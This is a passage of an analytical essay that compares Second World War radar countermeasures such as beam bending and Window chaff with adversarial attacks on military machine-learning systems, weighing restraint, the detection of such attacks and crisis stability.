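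This uncertainty protects the defender only if a failed attack would seriously hurt the attacker. An enemy who has to move his vehicles anyway loses little by painting the pattern on all of them. Attackers also lacked feedback before machine learning. According to the pamphlet from the USAF Test Pilot School, optical sensors don't transmit, so a crew trying to deceive one rarely learns whether the attempt is working. Pilots are nevertheless told to use every available countermeasure against such sensors.

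A defender can't reliably estimate his own safety from the attacker's doubt, because he doesn't know which networks the attacker has practised on. He can increase that doubt by switching to a sufficiently different network without announcing it.

### Secrecy and surprise in electronic warfare

Electronic warfare was less orderly than the equations of radar suggest. A radar's owner had the drawings, but the enemy had to photograph antennas, record transmissions or steal parts. In February 1942 British paratroopers raided Bruneval, on the French coast, and took home components of a Würzburg, a radar that aimed German anti-aircraft guns. British engineers learned from the components how the radar worked, which helped them build a jammer for it.

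The US Air Force pamphlet describes the history of aircraft countermeasures as largely a series of reactions, most of them crash programmes, that lagged well behind the weapons they were meant to defeat. In one of its examples, German bombers in 1940 found British cities using a pair of radio beams called Knickebein. One beam carried dots and the other dashes, and a pilot flying between them heard a steady tone. British engineers strengthened one side, which shifted the line of the steady tone, because the Germans would have noticed jamming and changed to another system. According to the pamphlet, German crews suspected the deception but kept quiet because their superiors had threatened anyone who doubted the system. The story may have been embellished in retelling, but it shows that people may not report a deception they have noticed, even when the physics is simple.

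The pamphlet says that the British also missed signals at first, because German agents with portable transmitters were guiding bombers over London by voice using frequency modulation, which British listeners weren't monitoring. Once the British found the signals, a linguist broadcast false orders to the pilots on the same frequency. In both episodes, each side understood radio well but had to discover how the other was using it.

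Armed forces also prepare surprises. A wartime reserve mode is a way of operating a radar or radio, such as an unused frequency or pulse pattern, that its owner keeps secret until war. An enemy's jammer may therefore work in tests against every signal recorded in peacetime but fail on the first day of war. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, on updating electronic warfare equipment, implements a policy on such modes that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 1990.

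A network's owner could keep a reserve network in the same way, but it would be harder to prepare. An engineer can choose a reserve frequency far from the usual one and know that noise on the usual frequency won't reach it, but no simple measurement guarantees that a reserve network has different weaknesses from the one in service.

### Chaff, from the first proposal to Hamburg

Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, traces the British work on chaff to 1937, when the physicist Frederick Lindemann prompted him to suggest that aircraft scatter strips of foil to imitate a bomber on an enemy's radar. The British did not test the idea properly until early 1942, when they found that strips of paper with metal on one side worked well if they were the right length. That length was about half the radar's wavelength, or 27 centimetres for the German Würzburg, which used a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres.

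The strips can be small because metal half a wavelength long resonates with the radio wave. Such a strip has a radar cross-section of roughly 0.15λ², averaged over every direction it might point as it falls, or about 0.043 square metres at the Würzburg's wavelength. A bundle of 2,000 strips could return as much energy as an object with a cross-section of 86 square metres, if the strips spread out and didn't shield one another. This fits Churchill's recollection that a bundle weighing a few pounds produced an echo much like an ordinary bomber's.

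Anyone who understood this could also calculate what chaff would do to their own radars. The British Chiefs of Staff approved its use in April 1942. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, pointed out that it would affect the radars in night fighters as well as those that aimed guns. The Chiefs then withdrew permission, because German bombers could use the same strips to blind British fighters.

Secrecy soon became a weak reason to delay using the strips. Webster and Frankland describe how the strips, code-named Window, became common gossip in the Royal Air Force and inspired a newspaper cartoon, while officials spread a rumour that the trials had failed. By the end of October 1942 a British intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle, but the head of Fighter Command still opposed using them.

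The Germans hesitated for the same reason. Churchill writes that when a German technician proposed such strips, Hermann Göring, the air force commander, impounded the papers and forbade anyone to mention them. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* also says that German planners feared giving the British a tool against German radar. But *Düppel considerations*, a web page about the papers of the German radar historian Fritz Trenkle, summarises a wartime timetable in which the air ministry called for immediate protective measures on 29 October 1942. In January 1943 a test establishment recommended investigating a method based on the Doppler effect. The timetable suggests that the ban was less complete than Churchill implies, and that German engineers had months to work on a defence before they needed it.

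A comparison of losses ended British restraint. In March 1943 the Air Staff estimated that Window would save 35 percent of the bombers Britain was losing to enemy action. Webster and Frankland think this was too optimistic, because it assumed that German guns and fighters would achieve nothing without radar. Even so, the comparison strongly favoured Britain. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, calculated that Window could have saved 230 British bombers between April and mid-July 1943, while German use of it might have saved 16 of theirs. The Chiefs of Staff delayed again until the Allies had landed in Sicily. On 15 July Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, was still worried about German bombing, but Churchill accepted responsibility, and the meeting authorised Window from 23 July.

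On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and their crews dropped a bundle of strips every minute. German searchlights wandered, gunners lost their aim, and British listeners heard confusion between German fighter pilots and their controllers. Only 12 bombers failed to return. Together, the four main British raids and the American attacks devastated the city and killed tens of thousands of civilians.

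| Night of the raid | Bombers sent | Share that failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 791 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | 787 | 2.2% |
| 29 July | 777 | 3.5% |
| 2 August | 740 | 4.0% |

German controllers noticed the deception at once and changed their tactics within three nights. They stopped directing each fighter to a particular bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream, so pilots could look for targets themselves. British losses rose partly because of this change, but also because losses usually grew when a city was raided repeatedly, and because the bombers on the last raid flew through violent thunderstorms. German engineers demonstrated a Doppler device for the Würzburg radar on 10 August, 17 days after the first raid. By early 1944 British losses were higher than ever, partly because German crews had learned to track the bombers'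 own radar and radio emissions.

Window's lasting benefit was smaller than the first night suggested. Webster and Frankland give a loss rate of 4.7 percent for the preceding campaign against the Ruhr and 4.1 percent for raids on Germany from 24 July to mid-November. Bombers often flew farther on the later raids, which would have raised losses without Window, but many of the targets had weaker gun defences.

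The Germans did copy the tactic. According to the USAF Test Pilot School, they first used chaff at Bizerte, in Tunisia, on 6 September 1943, when Allied radars showed more than 200 aircraft but fewer than 50 were there. But Germany had too few bombers by then to do much with it. Webster and Frankland treat the sixteen-month British delay as the result of a successful bluff by a declining bomber force. The British could use physics to predict what chaff would do to a radar, but they needed intelligence to judge how much harm the enemy could do with it. As late as June 1943, the Air Ministry cut its estimate of the largest raid that German long-range bombers could mount from 150–200 aircraft to 75–100.

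### Whether opaque weaknesses could support restraint

Besides holding back chaff, the British refrained from jamming German radio communications until November 1941 for fear of retaliation. In the First World War, armed forces limited their jamming because they wanted to keep listening to the enemy's signals, as Price (1985) notes in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*. This restraint didn't need a treaty, because each side weighed what it would gain against what it might lose.

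Both sides held back from using chaff for fear of imitation. They knew that their own radars were vulnerable, that the enemy could copy the strips as soon as he saw them, and that they would notice if he did. An attack on a neural network may not meet these conditions. A German soldier who picked up a strip could measure it and work out which radars it would disturb. Someone who finds a patterned patch can photograph it, but the copy may have no effect on the networks of the country that made the patch, in which case that country has less reason to fear imitation.

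Networks with a common origin are closer to the case of chaff. If two armed forces had both adapted the same public base model, a pattern that fooled one side's drones might also fool the other's. Each side could test a pattern on its own drones, much as the British tested chaff on their own radars, and might then decide to keep it secret. But each would have to know or suspect that the other used the same model, and armed forces have good reason to hide which model they use.

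Detecting a violation is the greater difficulty. Chaff was obvious to every radar operator near Hamburg, but an attacker need not fear retaliation from a defender who never learns that a pattern hid a vehicle. An attacker might still be cautious if he doesn't know how an enemy's weapon will react, because it might fire at civilians or his own troops. Kwik explains that a hacker who seizes control of a weapon takes on the legal duties of an attacker, but that the legal position is more complex when an altered object merely makes the weapon misclassify something. This uncertainty about the law gives armed forces a reason to think before using such methods, but no clear rule to agree on.

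A military could more easily verify restraint in deploying machine learning within its own forces, because it decides which tasks to give a network. In a white paper for the defence community, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued that militaries should hold back from certain uses of machine learning until they better understand attacks on it and can defend against them. However, a force that waits may fall behind one that doesn't.

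### Arguments about crisis stability

Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side would gain much by striking first or has much reason to think the other is about to. The philosopher David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in IEEE Spectrum that attacks on machine learning could make military confrontations less stable. He wrote the article for a project at the Center for a New American Security, which announced it under the title *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020).

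Danks begins with the stock market's "flash crashes", in which automated traders reacted to one another in ways that nobody had planned, and asks whether military systems could do something similar. He argues that people find it hard to predict both when an attack on a network will work and how the network will then behave. A civilian owner might hope that nobody will bother to attack, but a military can't, because it sends machines into places that the enemy controls.

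He doesn't conclude that every such attack is destabilising. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign don't fool people, who can correct the machine, so he recommends keeping them involved in its decisions. His main concern is intelligence analysis, where programs sort more material than people can read. A leader might personally make the final decision about nuclear weapons but still rely on intelligence that an enemy has distorted. He thinks requiring programs to supply evidence might not solve this. The requirement could rule out the best-performing models, programs that run on the sensor itself may have discarded the original image, and there may be no time to check the evidence in a crisis.

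Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, repeats Danks's reasoning about unpredictability almost word for word and adds that the military has underestimated the subject. The repetition shows the argument's influence but isn't independent evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their experiments that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

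These positions conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues studied concealment and left out decoys, whereas a nuclear false alarm would come from detecting something that isn't there. Danks doesn't estimate how likely an attack on nuclear intelligence would be, and his examples are image classifiers, games and cars. He identifies a way a crisis could go wrong but doesn't show that the danger is large.

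Few governments would have a motive to convince a nuclear power that it was under attack, although a third party might. Hiding missiles is a more obvious aim, and it can either lower or raise the risk of nuclear war. A country that can hide its mobile launchers has less reason to fear losing them in a surprise attack, so it is under less pressure to fire early. But if the enemy's program wrongly reports that it has found all the launchers, the enemy may think it can strike first and survive.

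Danks considers the objection that intelligence services have always had to cope with deception, and answers that no ordinary trick would make an officer see a turtle as a rifle. But a strange error isn't necessarily more dangerous than a believable one. An analyst who looks at the turtle will immediately reject the label "rifle", whereas the operators at Bizerte had no such reason to reject 150 extra aircraft. Danks's case is dangerous mostly because no one is looking at the turtle.

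Quick repair may add to the pressure to act early in a crisis. If a defender can neutralise an attack within weeks of discovering it, the attacker has a reason to save it for an important moment and then use it everywhere at once. Window had its greatest effect on its first night, and a secret radar mode is also most valuable before the enemy has recorded it. A government holding such an attack in reserve may worry that a routine software update will disable it before war begins. It can't test the attack without risking discovery, so it may be tempted to act while it still believes the attack works.
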